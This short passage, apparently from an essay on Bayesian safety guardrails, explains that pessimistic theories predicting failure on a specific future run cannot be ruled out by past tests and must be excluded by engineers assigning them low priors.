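Even so, the engineers can't admit every pessimistic theory. Someone can always propose that the brakes will work until the 10,000th run and then fail. Until that run, this theory fits the data as well as the theory that the brakes are sound, so earlier tests can't count against it. If its posterior stays above α, the guardrail will block the 10,000th run, and similar theories could block all the others. The engineers can exclude such theories only by giving them very low priors, and they have to use their own judgement to set those priors because no test can determine them.
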